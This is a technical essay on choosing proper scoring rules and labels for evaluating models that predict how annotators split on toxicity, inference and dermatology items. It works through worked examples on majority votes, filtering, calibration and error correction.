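Suppose 95% of annotators would call a comment toxic. One model reports 99.9% and another reports 85%. Their excess losses are:

| Reported chance of yes | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss | Excess spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.001 |
| 85% | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.007 |

The 99.9% report scores better under the Brier and spherical losses, and the 85% report scores better under log loss. The Brier loss depends on differences between probabilities, and the 99.9% report is 4.9 percentage points from the true 95%, while the 85% report is 10 points away. Log loss depends on the ratios between probabilities. The true chance of a no is 5%, so the first model's 0.1% is too low by a factor of 50, while the second model's 15% is too high by a factor of only three.

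Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, observe that researchers have written far more about which rules are proper than about how to choose among them. They describe an empirical study by Merkle and Steyvers in which some proper rules ranked forecasters almost identically and others ranked them quite differently. An evaluator who averages several rules still has to choose their weights. Hu and Kash's simulations combined losses for simpler statistics to estimate a quantity such as a variance, and the best setting often gave one of the losses zero weight.

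One way to choose a scoring rule is to consider the decisions people will base on the predictions. Suppose a moderator hides a comment if the predicted share $p$ of people who would call it toxic is above $c$. Suppose also that hiding it gains $1-c$ if a random person would call it toxic and loses $c$ if not. If the true share is $a$, hiding the comment gains $a-c$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if $a$ is above $c$. A wrong prediction leads to a wrong decision only if $c$ lies between $p$ and $a$, and the mistake then reduces the average gain by $|a-c|$.

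A theorem by Schervish, which Waghmare and Ziegel cite, represents proper rules for yes/no items as weighted sums of such decisions over all possible thresholds. The excess loss is

$$\int_{\min(p,a)}^{\max(p,a)} |a-c|\;w(c)\,dc,$$

where $w(c)$ is the weight that the rule gives to threshold $c$. For the Brier loss, $w(c)$ is 4 at every threshold. For log loss it is $1/(c(1-c))$, which is also 4 at 50% but rises to about 101 at 99% and 1,001 at 99.9%. For the spherical loss it is about 2.8 at 50% and falls to 1 at either end.

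Log loss therefore suits uses where rare answers matter, such as flagging a message that even 1% of readers would take as a threat. It also suits a model that will simulate annotators' answers, because a label given zero probability would never appear. The Brier loss is a better default when decisions could depend on any threshold, or when the evaluator doesn't know which thresholds will matter. If the main question is which side of 50% an item falls on, the spherical loss gives the most weight to probabilities near 50%.

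The Brier loss also has a weakness on rare labels, because it barely penalizes a model for ruling them out. Suppose 1% of annotators would give some label, but the model gives it 0% and adds that 1% to another label. The excess Brier loss is only 0.0002, the same as for reporting 51% on an evenly split yes/no item. Under log loss, the first error has an infinite expected loss and the second an excess of about 0.0002.

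Annotator errors are a reason to prefer a bounded rule. If someone misclicks on a photograph of an obvious frog, and the model gave the chosen label a probability of one in a million, the log loss on that answer is 13.8, while the Brier loss is at most 2. Strictly speaking, the log loss penalty is justified, since misclicks are part of how annotators answer. But an evaluator who regards them as noise may want them to have less influence on the result.

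### Labels with an order

Suppose annotators rate comments as not toxic, slightly toxic or very toxic, and the sampled label is "not toxic". One model splits its prediction evenly between "not" and "slightly", and another splits evenly between "not" and "very". The log and Brier losses are the same for both models. The ranked probability score penalizes the second model more (0.50 versus 0.25) because its misplaced probability is further from the observed label.

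Each term of the ranked probability score is half the Brier loss for a yes/no question, such as whether the rating is "slightly toxic" or lower. The expected score is lowest only when the prediction gives the correct share of ratings at or below each level, and these shares determine the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a continuous version, for outcomes such as temperature, as the most popular rule for numerical forecasts in meteorology.

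When annotators are polarised, the ranked probability score can favour a model that misses the split. Suppose half would rate a comment not toxic and half very toxic. A model that reports one third for each of the three ratings has an excess loss of 0.056. A model that reports 70% not toxic and 30% very toxic has a higher excess loss, 0.080, even though it correctly gives the middle rating no probability. Under the Brier loss, the first model's excess loss is 0.167 and the second's is 0.080. The Brier loss is therefore the better choice for testing whether models can recognise polarised items, even when the labels are ordered.

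Some sets of labels, such as frog and truck, have no order, so the ranked probability score would depend on how the evaluator listed the categories. It is less clear whether natural language inference labels have an order. Jiang and colleagues note that few ChaosNLI items have high shares of both entailment and contradiction, which gives some support for treating neutral as a midpoint between them.

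### Clipping and rescaling

Evaluators often avoid infinite log losses by *clipping*, or replacing any very small probability with a minimum value. If they raise only the probability of the observed label, the rule stops being proper. Suppose the minimum is 1% and 2% of annotators would say no. The true report has an expected loss of 0.098, but a report of 100% yes has a lower one, 0.092, because a "no" label is then scored as if the model had given it 1%. If the evaluator instead limits both probabilities to between 1% and 99%, keeping their sum at one, no report has a lower expected loss than the true one, but all reports from 0% to 1% tie. It is safer for developers to replace the zeros themselves and submit probabilities that add up to one, so that the evaluator can use ordinary log loss.

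Waghmare and Ziegel list two changes to the loss that leave the best report the same: multiplying every loss by the same positive constant, and adding an amount that depends only on the observed label. Multiplying by weights that depend on the label can change the best report. Suppose only 20% of the labels in a test set are yes, and the evaluator balances the classes by giving yes labels a weight of 5 and no labels a weight of 1.25. For the 70/30 comment, the best reported probability of yes under any strictly proper rule then rises from 70% to $3.5/(3.5+0.375)$, or about 90%.

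A divisor that depends only on the item is less harmful, because a model that has the item's true distribution still minimizes its expected loss by reporting it. But many models don't have that much information. For example, a model might be given only the words of the comment that 90% of annotators would call toxic in one discussion and 50% in another. With equal weights, its best report is 70%. If the evaluator divides each Brier loss by the item's irreducible loss, 0.18 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, the best report rises to 79%. The division also gives items with near-unanimous answers a very large influence on the average. Dividing every model's final average by the same baseline average is safe for ranking, since it changes only the units.

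### Confidence in a single correct answer

Tests of language models on factual questions have a related scoring problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common grading methods encourage models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of right-or-wrong grading.

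Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth zero. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, while a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point. With a single target, the evaluator learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Learning more requires either many targets or a strictly proper rule, which covers every threshold at once.

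Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use such a rule in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model gives an answer and states its confidence $c$ that the answer is correct. Its reward is

$$y-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $a$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $a$, and the expected reward is then $a^2$. This rises with $a$, so the model also does best to choose the answer that is most likely to be correct.

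Log loss would not work in place of the squared term because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would receive an average reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

The researchers tested the method on a language model with seven billion parameters, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when training on correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Stating 62% confidence for every answer would also give a calibration error near zero, without separating right answers from wrong ones, but its mean squared error would be 0.235.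 The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence carried some, but not much, information about individual answers.

Both papers concern uncertainty about a single correct answer, where a better-informed model should give that answer a probability closer to 100%. On the comment that annotators split 70/30, a model that knows exactly how people disagree should stay at 70%, and "I don't know" would be the wrong response. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude questions whose right answer depends on context missing from the prompt.

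The argument against grading only the top answer also applies to label distributions, and a Brier term can still serve as a training reward, with a sampled label in place of the correct answer. The reward should cover the whole distribution, because confidence in the top label alone would show that a model expects 60% of people to choose neutral, but not how it expects the other 40% to divide. Damani and colleagues scored only one answer at a time because a language model can't practically list and score every possible answer to an open question. But annotators choose from a short fixed list, so a model can report a probability for every label.

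## Choosing which label to score against

Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is the distribution of whatever label the evaluator scores against. If that label is one random annotator's answer, the best report is the distribution of annotators' labels. If it is the result of a vote, the best report is the distribution of vote results, which can be quite different, so even a strictly proper rule can reward misreporting the annotators' labels.

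### Majority labels

Suppose the evaluator asks three random annotators about the 70/30 comment and keeps the majority label. That label is yes if all three say yes or exactly two of them do, which has a probability of

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3\;=\;0.343+0.441\;=\;0.784.$$

A model that knows the split exactly now does best to report 78.4%. With five annotators, the majority is yes if three, four or five of them say yes:

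$$10\times0.7^3\times0.3^2+5\times0.7^4\times0.3+0.7^5\;=\;0.837.$$

The best report moves further from 70% as the number of voters grows:

| Label used for scoring | Best report of yes | Excess Brier loss for reporting 70% | Excess Brier loss for reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 70% | 0 | 0.180 |
| Majority of 3 | 78.4% | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | 0.037 | 0.053 |
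| Majority of 7 | 87.4% | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | 0.098 | 0.012 |

With seven or more voters, reporting certainty in the more common answer scores better than reporting the true split. Adding annotators makes the stored majority label a worse stand-in for one person's answer, even though it usually improves a dataset. This distortion doesn't affect comments on which everyone agrees, or comments that divide people evenly, since the majority is then equally likely to go either way.

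If the dataset records how many people voted on a yes/no item, the evaluator can partly fix this by converting each reported yes share into the probability that most of those voters say yes, and scoring that probability against the majority label. For five voters, a report of 70% becomes 83.7%. When the split is certain, a model scores best on average by reporting it. But when a model assigns equal probability to yes shares of 50% and 90%, it scores best on average by reporting about 64%, even though the mean share is 70%. With 51 voters, reports of 80% and 95% both convert to almost exactly 100%, so the majority label is of little use for telling them apart.

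### Adjudicated labels

Some projects ask two annotators about each item and send disagreements to a third person, the adjudicator. On the 70/30 comment, both annotators say yes 49% of the time and they disagree 42% of the time. If the adjudicator says yes with probability $s$, the final label is yes with probability

$$0.49+0.42\,s.$$

An adjudicator drawn at random from the same population has $s=0.7$, which gives 0.784, the same as a majority of three. If the adjudicator is a senior moderator, the best report is 0.91 when the moderator considers the comment toxic ($s=1$) and 0.49 when the moderator considers it harmless ($s=0$). A model scored on these labels has to predict one senior person's views, which count most on the comments that divide people. If the annotators instead discuss the comment until they agree, the result depends on who persuades whom as well as on $q$.

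Adjudication makes sense when the first two annotators missed something that a closer look would reveal, but it can't add information that the item lacks. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates uncertainty from unreliable annotators, which better training or more annotators can reduce, from uncertainty that remains because a photograph shows too little. It argues that adjudication generally can't resolve the second kind.

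### Filtered items

Another common practice is to drop the items on which annotators disagree. Suppose an evaluator has many comments that each split people 70/30, collects five votes on each, and keeps only the comments on which at least four votes agree. The chances of five, four, one and zero yes votes are 0.168, 0.360, 0.028 and 0.002, so about 56% of the comments survive. The average share of yes votes among the survivors is

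$$\frac{1\times0.168+0.8\times0.360+0.2\times0.028+0\times0.002}{0.559}\;=\;0.83.$$

The best report rises from 70% to 83% if the evaluator draws the scoring label from those same five votes, and to 94% if the evaluator scores against their majority label.

A vote from a sixth annotator, who played no part in the filtering, would still be yes 70% of the time. Scoring against fresh votes therefore avoids the filter's bias when the model predicts each item's yes share exactly, but not when its predictions average over items with different shares. Suppose half the comments have a yes share of 50% and half have 90%, and the model predicts 70% for all of them. The filter keeps 37.5% of the first kind and 92% of the second, so a fresh vote on a remaining comment would be yes 78% of the time. The model's 70% is correct for the full set of comments but would look underconfident on the filtered one.

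Filters can also make a test set harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts from 318 cases that three dermatologists all judged gradable. The researchers kept the 78 for which they could work out from the published labels which dermatologist gave which diagnoses. That criterion concerns the format of the data, but the cases they kept had a weaker consensus and lower average confidence than the 240 excluded cases.

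### Voted labels and calibration

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when developers correct a model's confidence using majority labels, which the paper calls voted labels. Its first dataset is artificial, with points in three clusters. All points in the left cluster belong to class 0, and all those in the right cluster belong to class 2. In the middle cluster, annotators would choose class 1 for 70% of the labels and class 2 for 30%, so the voted label there is always class 1.

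The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels and then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a shared number $T$. Predictions become sharper when $T$ is below 1 and softer when it is above 1. Fitting to the voted labels gave $T = 0.62$. This reduced calibration error against voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against sampled labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections gave 9.70% and 9.65%, and nearly all the remaining error came from the middle cluster. Complete confidence there would overstate the 70% share by 30 percentage points. If the cluster holds a third of the data, the overall error would be about 10%, close to the measured values.

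The proof explains the direction of the error. Suppose a group of items has the same voted label, a share $q$ of annotators would choose that label, and the model already gives it a probability above $q$. The log loss on the voted label keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, so these items pull $T$ down. The log loss against the full label distribution is lowest when the probability is about $q$, so the same items pull $T$ up. Other items also affect the final value, but fitting to voted labels always gives a lower $T$ than fitting to the distribution. For an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10H, $T$ was 2.03 when fitted to voted labels and 3.18 when fitted to the distribution.

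In a second result, the error grows with annotators' disagreement. This result assumes that the model's confidence is about the same on contested and uncontested items, while the top label's share falls as disagreement rises. The gap between confidence and share must then widen, so the conclusion follows mostly from the assumption. The measurements support the conclusion, since the error rose steadily with disagreement in all three dataset-model combinations that the paper plots.

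Tao and colleagues ran their main tests on four benchmarks, with two models on each. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real votes. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain skin lesion images, for which the researchers generated artificial votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. These votes depend only on an image's recorded diagnosis, so a blurry melanoma and a textbook one get the same expected split. This makes the two skin benchmarks weaker evidence about real disagreement.

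The researchers compared three targets for temperature scaling: the voted label, one annotation per item drawn at random from its votes, and the full vote shares. These are the results for the first model on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Calibration error: voted label | Calibration error: one annotation | Calibration error: full shares | Log loss: voted label | Log loss: one annotation | Log loss: full shares |
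|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.293 |
| ChaosNLI | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| ISIC 2019 (artificial votes) | 18.72% | 10.09% | 9.76% | 1.661 | 1.149 | 1.149 |
| DermaMNIST (artificial votes) | 22.25% | 5.07% | 5.13% | 1.637 | 1.388 | 1.388 |

Calibration error here is measured against sampled labels and averaged over 100 draws per item. In all eight settings, the error computed from one annotation per item was within 0.6 percentage points of the error computed from the full shares. The log losses, which also depend on how well a model distinguishes between items, also agree almost exactly.

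One annotation per item is enough here partly because the method fits a single number, $T$, to hundreds or thousands of items, so the noise in individual labels averages out. On CIFAR-10H, repeated draws of one annotation per image gave an average $T$ of 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 3.18 when fitted to the full label shares. One annotation would give far less information about how annotators split on a particular image.

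More flexible corrections did not solve the problem with voted labels. The most flexible one in the study recalculates the output for each class from the outputs for all the classes. When fitted to voted labels, it did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight settings. When fitted to the full shares, it reduced the CIFAR-10H error to 1.25%. Taking the vote over more annotators per image also increased the error, which fits the arithmetic for majorities of three, five and seven.

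When annotators disagree, a voted label is the wrong target to fit to, but the paper's own results show that a single sampled annotation works as well as the full shares. Both are one-hot labels, so the paper's discussion of scoring rules is too broad when it describes fitting to a one-hot label as aiming at the wrong target whenever annotators disagree.

### Expert disagreement in dermatology

Voted labels for skin conditions can hide diagnoses that matter. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues studied a dataset in which dermatologists ranked the plausible conditions for each case, choosing from 419. The usual method weights each condition by one divided by its rank, adds up the weights across dermatologists, and treats the condition with the highest total as correct.

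In one case, six dermatologists were mostly split between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The researchers treated the combined rankings as uncertain and repeatedly drew plausible versions of them, in which the two conditions sometimes swapped places. One model's top three included hemangioma but not melanoma, and this list contained the leading condition in 70% of the draws. Another model's top three included both, and contained the leading condition in every draw. If hemangioma is stored as the only correct answer, both models get full marks.

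In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition was seriously uncertain. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and scoring against the fixed answers typically overstated accuracy. When the researchers also checked whether models identified the second and third conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

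A companion study, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023), concerns models that return a set of possible diagnoses. *Conformal prediction* calibrates the threshold for including a label so that, on average, the set contains the correct label with a chosen frequency. When the researchers calibrated the threshold on voted labels with a target of 73%, the sets contained the voted label about that often but covered only 62% of the weight that the dermatologists had given to the various conditions. The researchers then calibrated the threshold on ten labels per case, drawn from the dermatologists' combined distribution. The sets then covered 73% of the weight, and their average size grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Longer sets are less convenient for doctors, but the shorter ones had met the target only by leaving out diagnoses that some of the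 dermatologists considered plausible.

### Drawing the label

An evaluator scoring predicted label distributions first has to specify whose answers the evaluation represents. "People" is too vague, because adult users of a website, trained moderators and the targets of an insult may produce different distributions of labels for the same comment. The evaluator should also decide whether each person counts equally. In many datasets a few workers supply a large share of the labels, and drawing at random from the stored labels gives those workers more influence than drawing at random from the workers.

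If the available annotators don't match the population, weights can correct the imbalance. Suppose half the population is under 40 and 80% of that half would call the comment toxic, while 60% of the older half would. The population's yes share is 70%. If 80% of the annotators are under 40, a randomly drawn label will be yes 76% of the time. The weight for each annotator's loss is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators, which is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for the younger group and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for the older one. The expected loss is then

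$$0.8\times0.625\,L_{\text{young}}+0.2\times2.5\,L_{\text{old}}\;=\;0.5\,L_{\text{young}}+0.5\,L_{\text{old}},$$

where each $L$ is the expected loss within that group. The best report returns to 70%.

These weights, unlike those that balance yes and no answers, depend only on who the annotator is, so they restore the population that the evaluator chose. However, they give a few older annotators a large influence on the result, and in this example 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. The correction also assumes that the older annotators answer like older people in general. If the dataset has no older annotators, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

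The evaluator should also draw each label without regard to the model's prediction. Rechecking only the items that a model seems to get wrong breaks this rule. Suppose a model leans toward yes on the 70/30 comment, and whenever the sampled label is no, the evaluator asks a second annotator and uses that answer instead. The final label is then yes with probability $0.7+0.3\times0.7=0.91$. If the model leaned toward no, the same procedure would produce a yes only 49% of the time. The procedure shifts the label toward whichever answer the model favors, so a yes-leaning model gets its best expected score by reporting 91% instead of 70%. Rechecking is safe if the evaluator chooses the items at random or rechecks all of them. Annotators should also answer before they see any model's prediction, since it might influence them.

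The evaluator should keep items on which annotators were closely split. The evaluator can remove items for reasons that don't depend on the votes, such as a file that failed to load or a comment in the wrong language. But removing items because the votes were close means the score only measures how well the predictions match the votes when annotators mostly agree.

### Fixed panels and known annotators

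Sometimes the same four people label every item. Scoring against one of their labels, drawn at random, still gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but only for those four people, not for the wider population they came from. If each always gives the same answer to the same comment, the yes share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If 70% of the wider population would say yes, four people drawn from it at random would all say yes 24% of the time, and two or fewer would say yes 35% of the time.

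Such accidents largely cancel out over a large test set when new people label each comment, but they may not with a fixed panel, because a person who is strict about one comment is probably strict about others. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), five annotators judged whether tweets contained arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. When the other four agreed, one annotator dissented 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. Labeling more tweets would measure these five people's habits more precisely, but it wouldn't show how common such habits are among other annotators.

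The target also changes if the evaluator gives the model information about the annotator. The best report is then the probability of a yes given that information. In the example with two age groups, a model given the annotator's group should report 80% or 60%, and its expected Brier loss falls from 0.42 to 0.40. With enough information to predict every person's answer, the loss on the same comment can fall to zero. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that receive the same information about annotators. To recover a prediction for the whole population, the evaluator can get a prediction for each kind of annotator and average them, weighting each by that kind's share of the population.

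Pastor and Oostdijk use annotators' identities without giving them to the model. The model makes one prediction per tweet, and the researchers check whether the votes to which it assigns the lowest probability are also unusual for the people who cast them. This could help find careless answers, but as they point out, an unusual vote is not necessarily a mistake.

### Annotators' mistakes

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the labels people give, including their mistakes. Suppose 70% of annotators believe a comment is toxic, but everyone clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The best report is then the expected share of recorded yes answers, $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, or 66%. For a comment that everyone considers toxic, the best report is 90%. These reports are correct if the purpose is to simulate the labeling process, but an evaluator who wants to learn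 what people think needs to separate mistakes from opinions.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines differing labels as genuine variation when annotators have valid reasons for them, and a label as an error when the reason for it is invalid. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. Two months later, the same four annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label, without knowing who had written it. Each explanation received four judgments, including one from its own author, for a total of 7,732.

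Annotators who later reject their own explanation for a label have probably made a mistake, whatever the majority thinks. Chew and colleagues used these data to compare two definitions of error. When they counted every label that differed from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for others. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. But it suggests that an evaluator who deletes minority votes as errors will mostly delete opinions that people still hold on reflection.

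The four annotators also differed greatly in how often they rejected their own work. In Chew and colleagues' model, an annotator one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average odds of doing this. That estimate is rough because it comes from only four people, and the differences may reflect how severely they judge explanations as well as how carelessly they label.

An evaluator can remove the rejected labels and draw the scoring label from the rest. In the example with wrong clicks, this leaves 63 correct yes answers and 27 correct no answers out of every 100, so the best report returns to 70%. If people who meant to say no clicked wrongly more often than people who meant to say yes, the deletions would remove a larger share of their votes, and the best report would exceed 70%. Asking people to explain and reconsider every label is also expensive. Weber-Genzel and colleagues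 tested automatic methods for finding the errors, but the best in 2024, the language model GPT-4, did worse than people.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often annotators make mistakes, a formula can correct the loss without identifying which labels are wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, developed this method for forecasts of yes/no events whose outcomes the evaluator sees only through an unreliable report. For annotators, the hidden outcome is the answer that a person meant to give. Let $e_1$ be the probability that someone who means yes is recorded as no, and $e_0$ the probability of the opposite error. The corrected losses are

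$$R(p,\text{yes})=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,\text{yes})-e_1\,S(p,\text{no})}{1-e_1-e_0},$$

$$R(p,\text{no})=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,\text{no})-e_0\,S(p,\text{yes})}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

If a person means yes, the evaluator applies the first formula with probability $1-e_1$ and the second with probability $e_1$. Averaging the two with these weights cancels the $S(p,\text{no})$ terms and leaves $S(p,\text{yes})$. Likewise, the average for a person who means no is $S(p,\text{no})$. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss the evaluator would have calculated from the intended answers.

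With a 10% error rate in each direction, a report of 70% on the example comment has corrected Brier losses of 0.08 for a recorded yes and 1.08 for a recorded no. Its expected loss is $0.66\times0.08+0.34\times1.08=0.42$, the same as without errors. A report of 66%, which was best before the correction, now has a higher expected loss of 0.423.

The correction makes individual scores noisier because it divides the difference between the two possible losses by $1-e_1-e_0$. For a 70% report, the difference rises from 0.80 to 1.00. If both error rates were 40%, it would be five times as large as without errors. If the two rates add up to 1, the recorded label carries no information about the intended one, and the formula divides by zero.

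The method also assumes that, given the label a person meant to give, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the features the model uses to predict. This is doubtful for annotators, who probably make more mistakes on long or confusing items. Suppose the evaluator uses the average error rate of 10%, but the true rate on the 70/30 comment is 25%. The recorded yes share is then 60%, and the best report under the corrected rule is $(0.60-0.10)/0.80$, or 62.5%, instead of 70%. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, assume equal error rates across tasks mainly so that they can learn the rates from data, and describe the assumption as an approximation.

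The 2020 paper estimates the rates without any correct answers. It needs three reports per task and measures how often one report is yes, two are both yes, and all three are yes. These frequencies give three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of tasks whose true answer is yes. The evaluator also has to know whether that share is above or below one half. Without that, the evaluator could not rule out that everyone is reversing their answers. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, the method recovered forecasters' true scores better than earlier methods that also used only other people's reports.

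This way of estimating the error rates fails when annotators genuinely disagree, because it assumes that each comment has one true answer and counts every minority vote as a mistake. Suppose 60% of comments have a yes share of 70%, the other 40% have a yes share of 20%, and nobody makes any mistakes. The three frequencies are then 0.50, 0.31 and 0.209, and solving the equations gives error rates of 30% and 20%. With these rates, the corrected rule rewards reports of 100% on the first kind of comment and 0% on the second, as a majority label from a very large panel would.

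The error rates therefore have to come from evidence about mistakes, such as check items with undisputed answers or a second round in which people review their own labels. Check items are usually easy, so they probably understate the error rate on difficult items. In the second round, some people will reject a label because they have changed their minds, and a count of rejected labels would include those changes as mistakes.

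## Scoring against the vote shares of a few annotators

Many datasets keep several votes per item, and evaluators often score a prediction by its distance from the vote shares. Suppose five random annotators vote on the 70/30 comment. The yes share must be a multiple of 20%, so a report of 70% never matches it exactly. If the evaluator uses cross-entropy or squared distance, 70% is still the best report, however few annotators vote. Several other popular measures reward a different report when there are few votes.

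### Cross-entropy and squared distance

Call the number of annotators $m$ and their vote shares $v$. If the annotators are random draws from the population, the share $v_k$ for each label averages out to $q_k$ over repeated draws. The *cross-entropy* between the votes and the prediction is

$$-\sum_k v_k\ln p_k,$$

which is the same as scoring each vote separately with log loss and averaging the results. The formula multiplies each share by a number that depends only on the prediction, so it is linear in the shares. Averaging over all the panels that the evaluator might have drawn therefore replaces $v_k$ with $q_k$. The result is the expected log loss, which is lowest at $p=q$.

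For squared distance, expanding the square gives

$$\sum_k(p_k-v_k)^2\;=\;\sum_k p_k^2\;-\;2\sum_k p_kv_k\;+\;\sum_k v_k^2.$$

The last term is not linear in the shares, but it doesn't depend on the prediction, so it can't change which report is best. The average over panels is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k(p_k-v_k)^2\;=\;\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2\;+\;\frac1m\Big(1-\sum_kq_k^2\Big).$$

The first part is the excess Brier loss. The second comes from which annotators happen to vote, and it shrinks as the panel grows. With five votes on the 70/30 comment, the expected squared distance is 0.084 for a report of 70% and 0.264 for a report of certainty.

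Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, worked out the general theory for comparing simulated temperatures with a limited number of observations. They call a distance *k-proper* if no forecast has a lower expected distance from $k$ random observations than the true distribution does. They prove that the excess loss of any proper scoring rule is $k$-proper for every $k$. Squared distance is the excess Brier loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the excess log loss. Many other distances favour the truth only in the limit of infinitely many observations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise against ranking models with these, because it is hard to know how many observations are enough.

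The order of the arguments matters for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Log loss corresponds to $\mathrm{KL}(v\|p)$. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|v)$, which appears in the 2013 paper, is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a label that nobody on the panel chose. With five votes on the 70/30 comment, that would happen 17% of the time.

Kohli scored language models by squared distance to the vote shares, among other measures. Kohli then retrained on distributions built from 80 of the 100 annotators, scored against the 20 held-out annotators, and reached the same conclusions.

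### Manhattan distance

The *Manhattan distance* is the sum of the absolute differences, $\sum_k|p_k-v_k|$, which is twice the total variation distance. For a yes/no item it equals $2|p-v|$, where $p$ and $v$ are the reported and observed yes shares. Raising the report slightly moves it closer to every vote share above it and further from every one below. This lowers the expected distance as long as more than half of the possible panels would give a share above the report. The best report is therefore the *median* vote share, which can differ from the mean.

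Suppose 90% of annotators would say yes to a comment and five of them vote:

| Yes votes | Probability | Distance from a 90% report | Distance from a 100% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected distance | | 0.236 | 0.200 |

The panel is unanimous 59% of the time, so the median share is 100% and a report of certainty does better than the truth. A unanimous yes has probability $q^m$, where $q$ is the true yes share. Certainty is therefore the best report whenever $q^m$ exceeds one half, or

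$$q\;>\;0.5^{1/m},$$

which is 0.871 for five annotators. On the 70/30 comment the median share is 80%. Reporting 80% has an expected distance of 0.334, compared with 0.346 for the true 70%.

The distortion fades as the number of votes grows:

| Votes per item | Best report if 70% would say yes | Best report if 90% would say yes | Certainty is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
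| 3 | 67% | 100% | 79.4% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 90% | 93.3% |
| 25 | 72% | 92% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 99.3% |

The median number of yes votes is within one vote of the average number, so the best report is within $1/m$ of the truth. The best report can be above or below the truth, as the 67% for three votes shows. With 100 votes per item, as in ChaosNLI, the problem is negligible for a model that knows $q$.

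Collecting more votes doesn't stop Manhattan distance from rewarding misreporting when a model is unsure of $q$. Suppose a model can't distinguish two kinds of comment. For the first kind, which makes up 60% of the comments, 95% of annotators would say yes. For the second kind, 45% would. The average yes share is 75%, which is the best report under any strictly proper rule. Under Manhattan distance, the best report is the median, 95%, even if the evaluator asks a million people about each comment.

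When an item has three or more possible labels, Manhattan distance tends to reward reporting zero for rare ones. With five votes, any label that fewer than 12.9% of annotators would choose has a median vote share of zero. If 90% would choose entailment, 5% neutral and 5% contradiction, the best report is 100% entailment.

### Other distances

*Euclidean distance* is the square root of the squared distance. For a yes/no item it equals the Manhattan distance divided by $\sqrt2$, so it has the same best report. With more labels the two differ, but when the evaluator has one vote per item, the best report under Euclidean distance still puts all probability on one label whenever more than half of annotators choose it. This happens because the square root is taken for each item before averaging. Averaging the squared distances first and then taking one square root gives the same ranking as squared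 distance.

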